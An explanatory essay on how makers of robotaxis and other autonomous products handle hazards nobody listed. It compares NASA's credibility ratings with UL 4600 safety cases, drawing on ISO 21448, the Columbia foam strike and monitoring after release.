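# Unforeseen Hazards in Autonomous Products: Maturity Ratings, UL 4600 and Feedback from the Field

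## Hazards nobody listed, and two ways to vouch for a product

An autonomous product is a machine that works without a person supervising each action. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are the best-known example. Before releasing such a product, the maker has to persuade regulators, customers and its own engineers that it is safe enough. Much of that effort goes into listing what could go wrong, estimating how bad each hazard would be, designing against it and testing the result. This method does not directly address hazards that nobody listed.

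In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, describes a small example of an unforeseen hazard. His team found that an early perception system (the software that turns camera images and other sensor data into a set of recognised objects) had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained on data from rain or construction zones, so it had few examples of people in yellow raincoats or high-visibility vests, and it mistook yellow objects for road signs.

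A *hazard* is a condition of the product or its surroundings that can lead to harm. In this case it was the system's failure to detect people in yellow. Until Koopman's team came across it, this hazard was an *unknown unknown*, meaning that the people assessing the product had not thought of it and so had not tested or analysed the product for it. Its discovery was a *surprise*, an event in testing or operation that reveals a missing requirement or a false assumption. With an ordinary bug, the requirement is right and the code departs from it, as when a programmer confuses feet with metres and the car brakes late. In the raincoat case, the code may have done everything its programmers intended. The failure came from an assumption, probably one that nobody noticed making, that the training pictures showed people in all the clothes people wear.

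### Whose ignorance?

The phrase "unknown unknown" leaves out who doesn't know, so it conflates at least three situations that call for different remedies.

A *missed hazard* is one that the team has overlooked but other people know well. Koopman gives examples that any local could supply: chairs that residents put out to hold a parking space, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, and students racing across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before class. The raincoat is also a missed hazard, since anyone who has driven past a school on a wet morning could have named it. Teams can find such hazards by asking more people or by consulting lists that others have compiled. UL 4600, the American standard for evaluating the safety of products that operate without human supervision, includes such lists. Koopman was a principal contributor to the standard.

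A *new combination* is harder to ask about, because every ingredient is familiar. Koopman imagines a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and signs, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined. A student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt is another such combination. Even twenty features, each either present or absent, give more than a million combinations.

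A *novel hazard* is one that nobody could have described before it appeared. Such hazards involve what *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance about some relevant aspect of the system, as opposed to inaccurate numbers for an aspect already in the model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) adds that the same aspect can be missing from the reference data. A perception test compares the system's output with what human labellers marked as really there, so if something is missing from both, the test reports no error.

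Clear examples of novel hazards are hard to give, and many candidates turn out to be missed hazards, because somebody had seen them before. The boundary between the two is blurred, but the distinction matters when something goes wrong. A company that says nobody could have foreseen an accident is claiming that the hazard was novel, and one should check whether it was missed instead.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

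The car industry has its own way of sorting what engineers know from what they don't. It is set out in ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose current edition is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked. ISO 21448 instead covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, because the designers specified the wrong thing or the system does not perform well enough. In an example from the predecessor document (ISO, 2019), a detection algorithm recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the object because no pedestrian moves that fast.

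The unit of analysis is the scenario, a sequence of scenes on the road. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who is about to step out between two parked cars. The scenario counts as hazardous if the automated car behaves hazardously in it, so the hazard depends on the car as well as the street. The collision, if it happens, is the hazardous event.

ISO classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas. The raincoat example illustrates three of them. If a person in a grey coat crosses in daylight, and the engineers have tested this and the car yields, the scenario is in Area 1, known and not hazardous. If a person in yellow crosses and the car does not react, but nobody on the team knows about this failure, the scenario is in Area 3, unknown and hazardous. Once the team has seen the failure, the scenario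 moves to Area 2, known and hazardous, and it moves to Area 1 when retraining has worked. Area 4 holds scenarios that nobody has thought of but that the car would handle well, so they need no action.

ISO's goal was to shrink Area 3 as far as an acceptable level of effort allows. Every hazardous scenario that comes to light moves into Area 2, and engineers then improve the function or restrict its use. Finally, the developer has to argue that what remains in Area 3 is small enough. The 2022 edition keeps this scheme. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), it calls for developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets a criterion fixed beforehand. To do this, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet testing. A new clause covers the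 time after release, when developers monitor the field and check, among other things, whether their earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. ISO is already revising the standard, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

How does anyone argue that a set is small without knowing what is in it? Developers search, and they count.

Engineers now search for unlisted hazards largely in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) turns descriptions such as "occlusion", "clutter" or "narrow passage" into simulated layouts and runs the navigation software through them. When the software violates a safety boundary, the framework flags an Area 3 scenario for engineers to move into Area 2. *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, by Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, proposes starting from known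 hazardous scenarios and varying their parameters. Both methods should be good at finding new combinations, but it is much less clear that they can find a novel hazard, since the simulator builds its scenes from things somebody has already named.

Counting goes by the rate of harm, whatever its cause. The example in the standard is automatic emergency braking, which can brake for an obstacle that isn't there and so bring about a collision from behind. As Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct it, the system should brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the average distance between such collisions,

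B = M / A,

where M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and A the number of rear-end collisions in that year. With invented figures of 700 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, B is 7 million kilometres, and the test fleet has to drive far enough to show that false braking is at least as rare as that. The statistics assume that events are independent and come at a constant rate.

Such a count includes triggers that nobody listed, which is its great advantage. But someone must first list the behaviours to be counted, and the calculation has to be repeated for each one. The distances required also become impractical as the harm becomes rarer. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Michael Wagner (2020) estimate that ten million test miles without a serious incident would still be a hundred times too few to prove that a car is as safe as a typical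 human driver. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing the mileage and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

### A score or an argument

Suppose a maker has done all this work. It still has to report the result in some form, and two forms compete.

A *maturity rating* is a score, usually on a scale of levels, for how well people have developed and checked a model or product. An assessor compares the evidence with a written description of each level and awards, say, a 3 out of 4. NASA's credibility scale for models and simulations is a well-developed example. Ratings are short, managers can use them to compare products, and a low score shows where work is lacking.

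UL 4600 defines a *safety case* as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a convincing case that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Koopman and Aaron Kane quote this definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). The argument is made up of claims, statements that are supposed to be true and that other statements rest on. The toy safety case below is for an imaginary robotaxi, and its three sub-claims roughly follow stages in the University of York's *SACE*, a guide to building such arguments for autonomous systems.

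| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| **Top claim.** The robotaxi is acceptably safe for carrying passengers in the city centre, by day, at up to 50 km/h | The three sub-claims below |
| It detects people in the road early enough to stop for them | Results from recorded street scenes and a test track |
| If a sensor or computer fails, it comes to a safe stop | Logs of tests in which engineers disabled each part in turn |
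| If conditions change to ones outside the top claim, it detects the change and pulls over | Simulated and staged fog, snow and darkness |

Real cases contain far more claims than this but have the same form. *When and How Severely* (2026) gives a compact case for a learned driving planner. Its goal is to show that the planner's behaviour under sensor noise stays within stated limits in each scenario, supported by a strategy, evidence and explicit assumptions.

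If the raincoat then turns up, the first sub-claim is false, the top claim has lost one of its supports, and the engineers can see which evidence to redo. In such cases, Koopman and Kane write, the builders of a safety case may have forgotten a reason why a claim could fail, or assumed something less true than they thought, and should update the argument. On the day of release, though, the table would have looked just as convincing to a reader who had never thought about raincoats.

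### What the top claim leaves out

The words "in the city centre, by day, at up to 50 km/h" in the top claim describe the robotaxi's *operational design domain*: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the product is meant to operate. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. Narrowing the domain is a real safety measure. A developer who worries about raincoats can forbid driving in the rain. (That still leaves the road worker in a yellow vest on a dry day.)

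Nobody can describe such a domain completely, however. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out that even on the motorway, one of the simplest places to drive, designers may overlook cyclists and pedestrians because the law forbids them there. More generally, they argue that anything physically possible can happen on a road. Any line between relevant and irrelevant conditions is therefore wrong somewhere, but engineers have to draw one because otherwise the specification would never end. Marko and colleagues use "unknown scenarios" for everything that can happen and that the vehicle has not met in testing. This is broader than "unknown unknown" as used here, since a team may think of a scenario but not get round to testing it.

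Machine learning makes the omissions harder to see. In conventional software, an engineer can at least read the requirements and ask what is missing. A learned component has no such text. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training data are the specification, so the engineer would have to notice that some pictures are missing from a set of millions. Koopman describes a system that has learned from dry roads and wet roads. It may arbitrarily treat a road that is still damp after rain as either one, yet the engineer who collected the data could believe in good faith that she had covered road surfaces. For the same reason, Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is in the world. Many edge cases really are rare, but there are so many kinds that together they matter (statisticians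 call this a heavy tail).

A learned component can also pick up a regularity that holds in its data but means nothing, as with yellow and road signs. The National Academies report notes that engineers who anticipate such a regularity can arrange the data to break it up. If they don't anticipate it, testing may not help, because people choose tests by human categories. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give a hypothetical case in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*. Because of accidental patterns in its training data, a planner has learned to use the colour of a person's shirt to predict whether that person will step into the street. The testers vary the pedestrian's size, the weather and the clutter in the scene, but they don't systematically vary shirt colour because no human driver would think it relevant. They finish believing that their tests have covered pedestrians.

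More thorough lists do not remove this bias. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with operating conditions to generate families of test scenarios, and scores how many of the combinations a test programme has covered. This is a sensible way to catch missed hazards, but a full score means only that the tests covered all the categories people drew up, and the network may use different ones. Koopman, Kane and Black add that the bias returns after a failure, when people use their own categories to explain why the car went wrong and then declare the cause fixed.

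Can any rating that assessors give a product before release reflect a hazard that nobody has listed, or does that require a safety argument that its owners keep revising while the product is in operation?

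## NASA's credibility scale: what a maturity rating can record

Engineers can't stage real collisions with pedestrians, so some of the evidence that a robotaxi is safe comes from simulation, and someone has to judge how far to trust it. NASA has the same problem with spacecraft and uses a maturity rating to address it. The current version of the rating is in NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024). The standard applies to models of products rather than the products themselves, but it sets out in unusual detail what evidence each score requires.

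Assessors score a model at two stages. When development ends, they score five factors: data pedigree, verification (checking that the model does what its specification says), validation (checking that its results match the real world), technical review and process management. When somebody uses the model to inform a decision, they score six more: how well the model suits this use, the pedigree of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness, technical review and management.

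Scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. There is no partial credit, so a model that misses one condition for level 3 gets a 2. The table condenses the definitions. Pedigree, review and management appear at both stages with nearly the same wording, so each has one row.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree of data and inputs | Some data known, with informal records of their source | Most data traceable to formal documents; uncertainties at least estimated | All data traceable to a good stand-in for the real system; the significant data accurate enough | All data traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
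| Verification | Informal checks, partly documented | Documented checks of all features; most important errors within requirements | Rigorous checks of the whole model; all important errors within requirements | Reliable checks of the whole model; all errors within requirements |
| Validation | A clear problem, and a concept of it that is correct and sufficient | Agreement with a similar system on some important results | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, on all important results and over much of its range | Agreement with the real system in its own environment, on all results and over its whole range |
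| Use assessment | Right type of model, but a new or very different use | Use within the model's limits; moderate differences from earlier uses | Use within the verified range; minor differences | Use within the validated range; nearly identical to earlier uses |
| Uncertainty | Sources named and described in words | Most sources expressed in numbers | Effect of all known sources on most results calculated | Full statistical analysis of all results, covering all known sources |
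| Robustness (sensitivity to changes in the inputs) | Guesses by analogy with similar problems | Known for a few variables (under 20%) | Known for many (20–50%) and for some combinations | Known for most (over 50%) and for many combinations |
| Technical review | Informal, internal | Formal, internal | Independent | Independent, with reviewers reproducing the results |
| Process management | Informal records of roles and requirements | Formal, approved records | Measured compliance with the process | Measurements and user feedback used for improvement |

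Each project chooses its own thresholds, since NASA sets no pass mark, and decision makers see the gap between threshold and score. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, had already separated required from achieved rigour in this way while NASA was preparing the first version of the standard. NASA also advises against combining the scores, so a 4 for good paperwork can't offset a 1 for poor agreement with reality.

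Sandia National Laboratories, which simulates nuclear weapons, has a similar scale. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, use four levels to rate six elements: geometric fidelity, physical fidelity, code verification, solution verification, validation, and the treatment of uncertainty. NASA's scale has no separate factor for geometric fidelity, which concerns how far the model simplifies shapes. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, call the scale a tool for eliciting expert judgement on how complete the methods are. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, insist that the scores must come with a discussion of the evidence. A high score describes the quality of the modelling work. Oberkampf and colleagues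 state that the scale does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application, or whether the engineered system meets its requirements.

### The foam strike on Columbia

NASA developed its standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003. Spaceflight Now, citing the investigators' summary, reported that a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and breached the leading edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered through the breach on re-entry.

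The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the strike while the shuttle was in orbit. They used Crater, an equation that engineers had developed for micrometeoroids during the Apollo programme and later adapted to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_F^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

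Here p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ_F is its density and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. For a given shape, density and speed, the depth grows in proportion to d. The validated range for d was 0.4 to 2 inches, and no test piece was larger than 3 cubic inches. The foam in the Columbia analysis was 6 inches across and had a volume of 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle.

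Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had overestimated the damage, so they considered its estimates conservative. The equation also ignored the tougher lower layer of each tile.

The wing's leading edge is made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. The engineers had a similar formula for it, which their predecessors had calibrated in 1984 on small cylinders of ice, then considered the only realistic threat. The formula predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one calculated trajectory hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. But because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would hold. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a panel from the shuttle Atlantis and broke a hole in the panel, as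 Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

The present scale would have flagged this use of Crater with a score of 1 at most for use assessment, because the foam was far outside the model's limits and nobody had used Crater during a mission before. NASA now requires a warning on any result from outside the validated range, stating which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and with what consequences. Such a warning might have helped, since the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the assumptions and uncertainty in the wing-edge analysis never fully reached the mission's managers.

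But a low score doesn't show which way a model errs. The engineers already had two reasons to discount Crater's alarming result, and a low score could have given them a third. The right response was to look at the wing, and engineers asked for pictures of it in orbit, but managers cancelled the request.

A rating in the 1980s would have helped less. An assessor of the ice formula would have asked whether the tests covered the conditions the wing would meet, and the experts on those conditions believed that ice was the only serious threat. The formula could therefore have earned a good score for validation. The danger was still imaginable, however, which makes it a missed hazard in the terms introduced earlier. During the mission, the shuttle manager Lambert Austin wrote in an e-mail that reviews had repeatedly concluded that catastrophic debris damage could not be ruled out, and he named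 the wing-edge panels among the most critical areas.

### A person under the car

Debris size is a variable in Crater's equation, so anyone can compare a new value with the tested range. A problem is harder to notice when the variable that matters is missing from the model.

Suppose a company simulates what its robotaxi does after hitting a pedestrian. The car is supposed to pull over to the kerb. In the simulation, the pedestrian always falls ahead of the car or to one side, and the program has no way to represent a body under the floor. The engineers have done everything else well, and the model scores 4 on all eleven factors. Then a real robotaxi knocks somebody down, the person ends up underneath, and the car pulls over with the person still there. (A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.)

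The crash does not itself change any score, because NASA expects people to renew the records when the real system or the model changes, and the crash has changed neither. Once engineers have studied the recordings and learned of the omission, they must log it as a defect and warn decision makers about it, but the scores stay at 4 until somebody assesses the model again.

At that point three scores fall:

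- **Validation** falls from 4 to 0 on a strict reading. Every higher level presupposes level 1, which requires a concept of the problem that is correct and sufficient. A concept of collisions that leaves out people under the car is not sufficient.
- **Use assessment** also falls to 0, because even level 1 requires that whatever the model leaves out be acceptable for the proposed use.
- **Uncertainty** falls to 2. Levels 3 and 4 cover all *known* sources of uncertainty, so the original 4 was correct by the wording. It stops being correct on the day the engineers learn of a source that they have not analysed.

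The other eight scores hardly change. The data are as traceable as before, and the code still does what its specification says. The engineers know how sensitive the results are to the existing variables just as well as before, although the position of a body under the car will be a new variable if they add it. The company would want new reviews, but the old ones were independent. A 4 for process management may even be justified, since the company is now using feedback from operation to improve the model. Anyone who ignored NASA's advice and averaged the scores would see a drop from 4 to about 3 after a failure that could kill someone.

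The warning about use outside the validated range would not have helped. An engineer produces it by checking inputs against their tested ranges, and here the relevant input did not exist. NASA also recommends recording significant effects and scenarios that the uncertainty analysis left out. This is good practice for deliberate omissions, but a team that never thought of a person under the car would not have recorded that scenario.

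### Same evidence, same score

There is a general argument behind this example. An assessor can award a score only on the evidence in hand. If E is the evidence and R the rating, then

R = f(E).

Suppose two robotaxis, A and B, have identical documents, test results and reviews. Their planners are learned components, and they differ in a way that neither company has noticed. When the car meets unusual resistance after a collision, A's planner keeps the car where it is, while B's tries to drive on to the kerb. Neither company has tested for a person under the car. B has a hazard that A lacks, but E is the same for both, so R is too, and the rating can't be used to tell which car has the hazard.

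This argument is valid, but it applies only to a particular hidden hazard in a particular product. Across many products, high scores may well go with fewer hidden hazards, since companies that search harder probably miss less. Testing this would require following products with different scores and counting what went wrong with each. Even if the correlation were strong, a regulator could use a product's score only to judge how much to worry about it, and nobody could tell from the score what to fix.

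A critic can also object that the same argument applies to safety cases, since a safety case on the day of release also depends on the evidence available then. A and B could have identical safety cases, each claiming that the car comes to a safe stop after a collision, but the claim would be false for B. If B's makers never opened the document again, it would be no more useful than a score for detecting the hazard.

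The objection is correct. Arranging the evidence as an argument does not uncover a hazard nobody has thought of, so any advantage a safety case has over a rating must come from how its owners use it after release.

A safety case has some advantage here because it makes claims about the product that events can contradict. B's claim about safe stops, for example, fails when the car drives on with a person underneath. Developers can prepare for this by tying each claim to a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold that shows when the claim has failed. Most of NASA's factors describe how people did their work, and a crash doesn't contradict a statement that the reviewers were independent.

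The difference is one of degree, though. NASA's validation factor does rate how well a model matches the real world, and the records NASA requires of assumptions, permitted uses and defects serve some of the purposes of a safety case. A company that kept those records and rescored its model after every serious event would learn more from operation than one with a long safety case not revised since launch.

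### What a rating can grade

Before release, a rating can still show that a model is being used in a way nobody has validated, as Crater was. It could also grade the search for hazards, for which NASA has no separate factor. Level 1 might stand for a meeting of the design team, level 2 for a check against published lists such as those in UL 4600, and level 3 for a search by outsiders who know the streets where the car will drive. Level 4 could require a measure of how well the search had worked. For example, an independent group could draw up its own list of hazards, and the assessor could count how many of them the company had already found. Statistical estimates of the hazards still unseen might also serve. A 4 on this scale would not identify a missing hazard, but it would be better evidence than a 4 for process management that few are missing.

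Before the first passenger gets in, an assessor can also inspect how ready the company is to monitor its product. The assessor can check whether the car records what happens after a collision, who looks at the recording and how soon, and whether the company can stop the whole fleet the same day. NASA partly covers this by requiring feedback for the top level of process management and by recommending that developers give users a way to report unusual results. A readiness score would deal with unlisted hazards indirectly, by grading how quickly the company could find out about one. It would be little help in predicting whether managers will act on what they find. In Columbia's case, the request for pictures reached the military before a manager stopped it.

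Finally, a rating can expire. NASA asks developers to record when a model becomes obsolete, meaning that changes to the real system have invalidated it. A robotaxi company could also have ratings expire after any surprise in the field. The 4 for validation would then lapse on the night of the crash instead of standing until the next assessment.

### Service records and software updates

A long record of safe use is a different kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on a list of hazards. If a product has carried passengers for many years without harm, unlisted hazards have had time to appear. NASA gives some credit for such a record, since level 4 for use assessment requires a use nearly identical to earlier ones.

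In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that people are right to trust airliners because of their service history. Catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems are supposed to happen only about once in a billion flying hours. No test programme could run long enough to demonstrate this, and no test reproduces real flight perfectly. But airlines fly an enormous number of hours, investigators study each accident closely, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what they learn from one aircraft still applies to the next. A radically new design would lose much of this support, however well it performed in tests.

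A service record can also give false comfort. During Columbia's last flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked up NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam. As she summarised them in an e-mail that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted, nothing had changed, and in 112 flights there had been no damage that threatened safety. She called this rationale "lousy". The arithmetic supports her. If each flight has the same probability q of serious damage, independently of the others, the probability of 112 flights without any is

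(1 − q)^112.

This is still 5% when q is 2.6%, or about one flight in 38, so the record could not rule out a very high risk. Foam had also hit the shuttle before, and in its rationale NASA treated those flights as successes rather than warnings. The appeal to an unchanged design resembles Downer's argument, but the shuttle had far too few flights to support it.

Robotaxis have the opposite problem, because their mileage grows quickly but their software keeps changing. The 2016 edition of NASA's standard scored this directly through a factor for a model's history. Level 4 required that changes to the model had "stabilized to inconsequential levels", and a major change reduced the score to 1. The 2024 level definitions compare only the uses, and leave significant differences from earlier releases to a separate risk assessment. The older factor is more informative for a learned driving system,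 because retraining a network to recognise people in yellow raincoats may also alter how it responds to road signs.

Suppose that a fleet drives 2 million miles a month and receives new driving software every month. Each version is replaced after at most 2 million miles. Koopman and Wagner estimate that it would take about a billion clean miles to show that a version was as safe as a typical human driver, and this fleet would need more than forty years to drive that far. The company could add up the miles of all versions, but this assumes that no update has made the car more dangerous, which is part of what the record was supposed to show.

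Much of the record survives a software update. The brakes and sensors are the same, so their service history still counts. Engineers can replay old near misses through the new software, but a replay becomes unreliable once the new version acts differently from the old one, because other road users would have reacted differently too. The list of known hazards also carries over, since a person under the car is a hazard whatever software is running. The uneventful miles carry over least well, and they were the only evidence in the record against unlisted hazards.

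## UL 4600: how the standard deals with unforeseen hazards

A robotaxi company that can't collect a billion clean miles before release has to rely on an argument that its cars are safe. UL 4600, published by the non-profit standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL), is the American standard for judging such arguments. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Michael Wagner, who ran the safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk there, and his colleague Koopman later led the technical work. A panel of 31 experts from car developers, insurers, universities, the US government and a consumer group voted to approve the text.

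The panel's voting version dates from December 2019. UL published the first edition in April 2020, the second in March 2022 and the third in March 2023. The third edition extended the standard to self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

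### What an assessor judges

Koopman told Mobility Engineering that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case, not the product. An assessor checks whether the case's claims, argument and evidence are reasonably complete and well formed. UL (2020) announced on publication that the standard contains no pass mark for safety, no rules for road testing and no level of acceptable risk. Companies choose their own sensors and design process. Many combine UL 4600 with narrower standards, as *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) does.

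The safety case has to cover what UL calls the *item*, which is the vehicle and everything else its safety depends on, such as infrastructure and support services. This wide definition helps prevent omissions, because a team that thinks only about the car may forget the map server. But UL (2023) leaves out how well people supervise the vehicle, whether from the driver's seat or a remote control room. This excludes the alertness of test drivers, even though the project began in the aftermath of the Tempe crash.

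### Prompt elements

The core of the standard consists of numbered clauses, each stating a requirement. Under each clause is a list of *prompt elements*, matters that a safety case must or should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the five grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. The first four run from the strictest to the most optional, and a pitfall is a mistake to avoid.

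Some prompts are very specific, such as those in the first edition that mention lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Others concern how a company estimates risk or uses operational data, as in the examples below. The perception clause comes from the voting version, as described in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. The prompt on total risk is from the 2023 edition, and the remaining descriptions follow Ratiu and colleagues.

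| Place in the standard | What UL asks of the developer |
|---|---|
| Clause 8.4.1, on perception | Support the claim that perception works acceptably with at least two figures: how often the system misses real objects, and how often it reports objects that aren't there |
| Prompt 6.1.1.3.a, on risk | Add up the risks of the whole item (highly recommended) |
| Prompt 6.5.1.3, on reducing risk | Predict the remaining risk from early-warning measures, compare the prediction with the harm that follows, and recalibrate (highly recommended) |
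| Prompt 14.6.2.2, on software updates | Consider whether the update also calls for new safety performance indicators (required) |

The prompt on total risk corrects a weakness in checking hazards one at a time. If a car has 200 hazards and each contributes 1% of the tolerable risk, each one looks negligible, but together they come to twice the limit. The total still leaves out any hazard that has not been identified.

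The perception clause has a similar limit. Measuring how often the system misses objects will reveal a problem with yellow raincoats only if the test data include enough people wearing them.

According to UL (2019), the voting version and the first edition are almost identical. The second edition changed more. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking, and a new requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand. The third edition extended the scope beyond light road vehicles, the worked example in 2020, to trucks and vehicles that travel as a team.

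### Five measures against omission

The standard's first measure against unforeseen hazards is its prompt lists. Koopman described the standard in UL's announcement as a set of requirements and lessons learned, so a new company can start from hazards that others have already encountered. These lists mainly help with missed hazards.

A company may exclude a prompt from its operational design domain, but it must argue that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a company that forbids driving in snow must still explain what happens when unforecast snow falls during a trip. It might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and that this will happen too rarely to matter.

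Suppose, with invented figures, that snow stops a fleet's cars on 20 of their million trips a year, and that one such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision. The company can then expect one collision in fifty years. But this calculation treats the 20 stops as separate events. Snow would probably stop most of those cars on the same afternoon, perhaps on the road to a hospital, and the calculation doesn't account for an ambulance stuck behind them. The prompt made the team think about snow, but they could still have missed its most dangerous consequence.

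UL also warns developers that the lists are not exhaustive. It calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects teams to add hazards specific to their product and its surroundings. A company therefore can't excuse an omission by pointing out that UL omitted the same hazard. The warning is hard to enforce, however, because UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a log of hazards but accepts any reasonable method of compiling it. An assessor can't tell from the standard whether a team has added enough hazards.

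Independent assessment is the third measure. Koopman (2021), in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, explains that it has two parts. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance, and an independent assessor audits the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability. The assessor can be a company employee, although Koopman encourages using an outside firm. In 2019 the standard's designers had argued for external assessment, partly to ensure that the process captured lessons.

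This division of labour is poorly suited to finding unlisted hazards. The people who examine the technology most closely are close colleagues of those who overlooked something. The independent assessor spends much of the time checking that claims connect to evidence, which can't reveal a hazard nobody has thought of because there is no claim about it to check.

Monitoring in operation, the fourth measure, depends less on foresight. Developers must attach safety performance indicators to claims, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a failed claim can expose an edge case missing from the original argument. Ratiu and colleagues caution that there may be no sufficient set of indicators in an open world.

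Finally, UL can revise the standard so that a hazard that surprised one company is added to the prompts for all the others. Anyone can propose a change at any time. Koopman expected updates every year or two, with a transition period because frequent changes would force companies to keep rebuilding their safety cases. UL kept roughly to this schedule through the third edition in March 2023, but had not published a fourth more than three years later. The third edition predates Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash in October 2023 and everything robotaxi operators have learned since. A company can add those lessons to its own safety case, but a newcomer won't find them in UL's lists.

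### Deciding on release when the risk is unknown

A company with a complete safety case still doesn't know how often its car will kill someone. Most of the evidence comes from carrying passengers, which the company is not supposed to do until it has evidence that the car is safe. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose a way to decide whether to deploy the car before most of that evidence exists.

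They start from *positive risk balance*, a common criterion under which an automated car should cause less harm than human drivers do. Before release, a company can predict that its car will meet this criterion but can't confirm it. Under *positive trust balance*, it may release the car if it has good grounds for the prediction and a reliable way of finding out whether the prediction is wrong. The proposal amounts to four questions:

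1. Has the company analysed, simulated and tested the car as far as is reasonably practicable?
2. Has it engineered the car rigorously, and avoided known bad practices such as training a network on the data reserved for validating it?
3. Will it monitor the car in operation and respond to every incident, including near misses?
4. Is its safety culture strong enough to make that commitment credible?

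Testing can't answer the safety question alone because of the heavy tail. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company with 10 million miles of road tests and 100 million miles of recorded driving, from which it builds 10 billion miles of simulation. If a kind of event occurs on average once in 100 million miles, independently each time, the chance that the recordings contain no example of it is

e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

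Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds of event (the number is invented). The recordings will miss about 370 of them, which together will occur about once every 270,000 miles. If one occurrence in 370 is fatal, they will cause a death every 100 million miles. If the target is one fatal crash in that distance, this leaves no room for fatal crashes from any other cause. More simulation won't necessarily help, since the company bases its simulations on the same recordings.

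The promise to monitor the car can therefore make a large difference to the release decision. Suppose engineers see a 90% chance that their car will cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and a 10% chance that it will cause four times as many. Relative to the human rate, the expected number of deaths is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85.

This is a positive risk balance in expectation, but with a one-in-ten chance of a very dangerous car. If the company noticed the bad case and brought the rate down to 0.5 after one year, the expected average over five years would fall to 0.57. More importantly, the bad case would expose people to a car four times as deadly as a human driver for one year instead of five.

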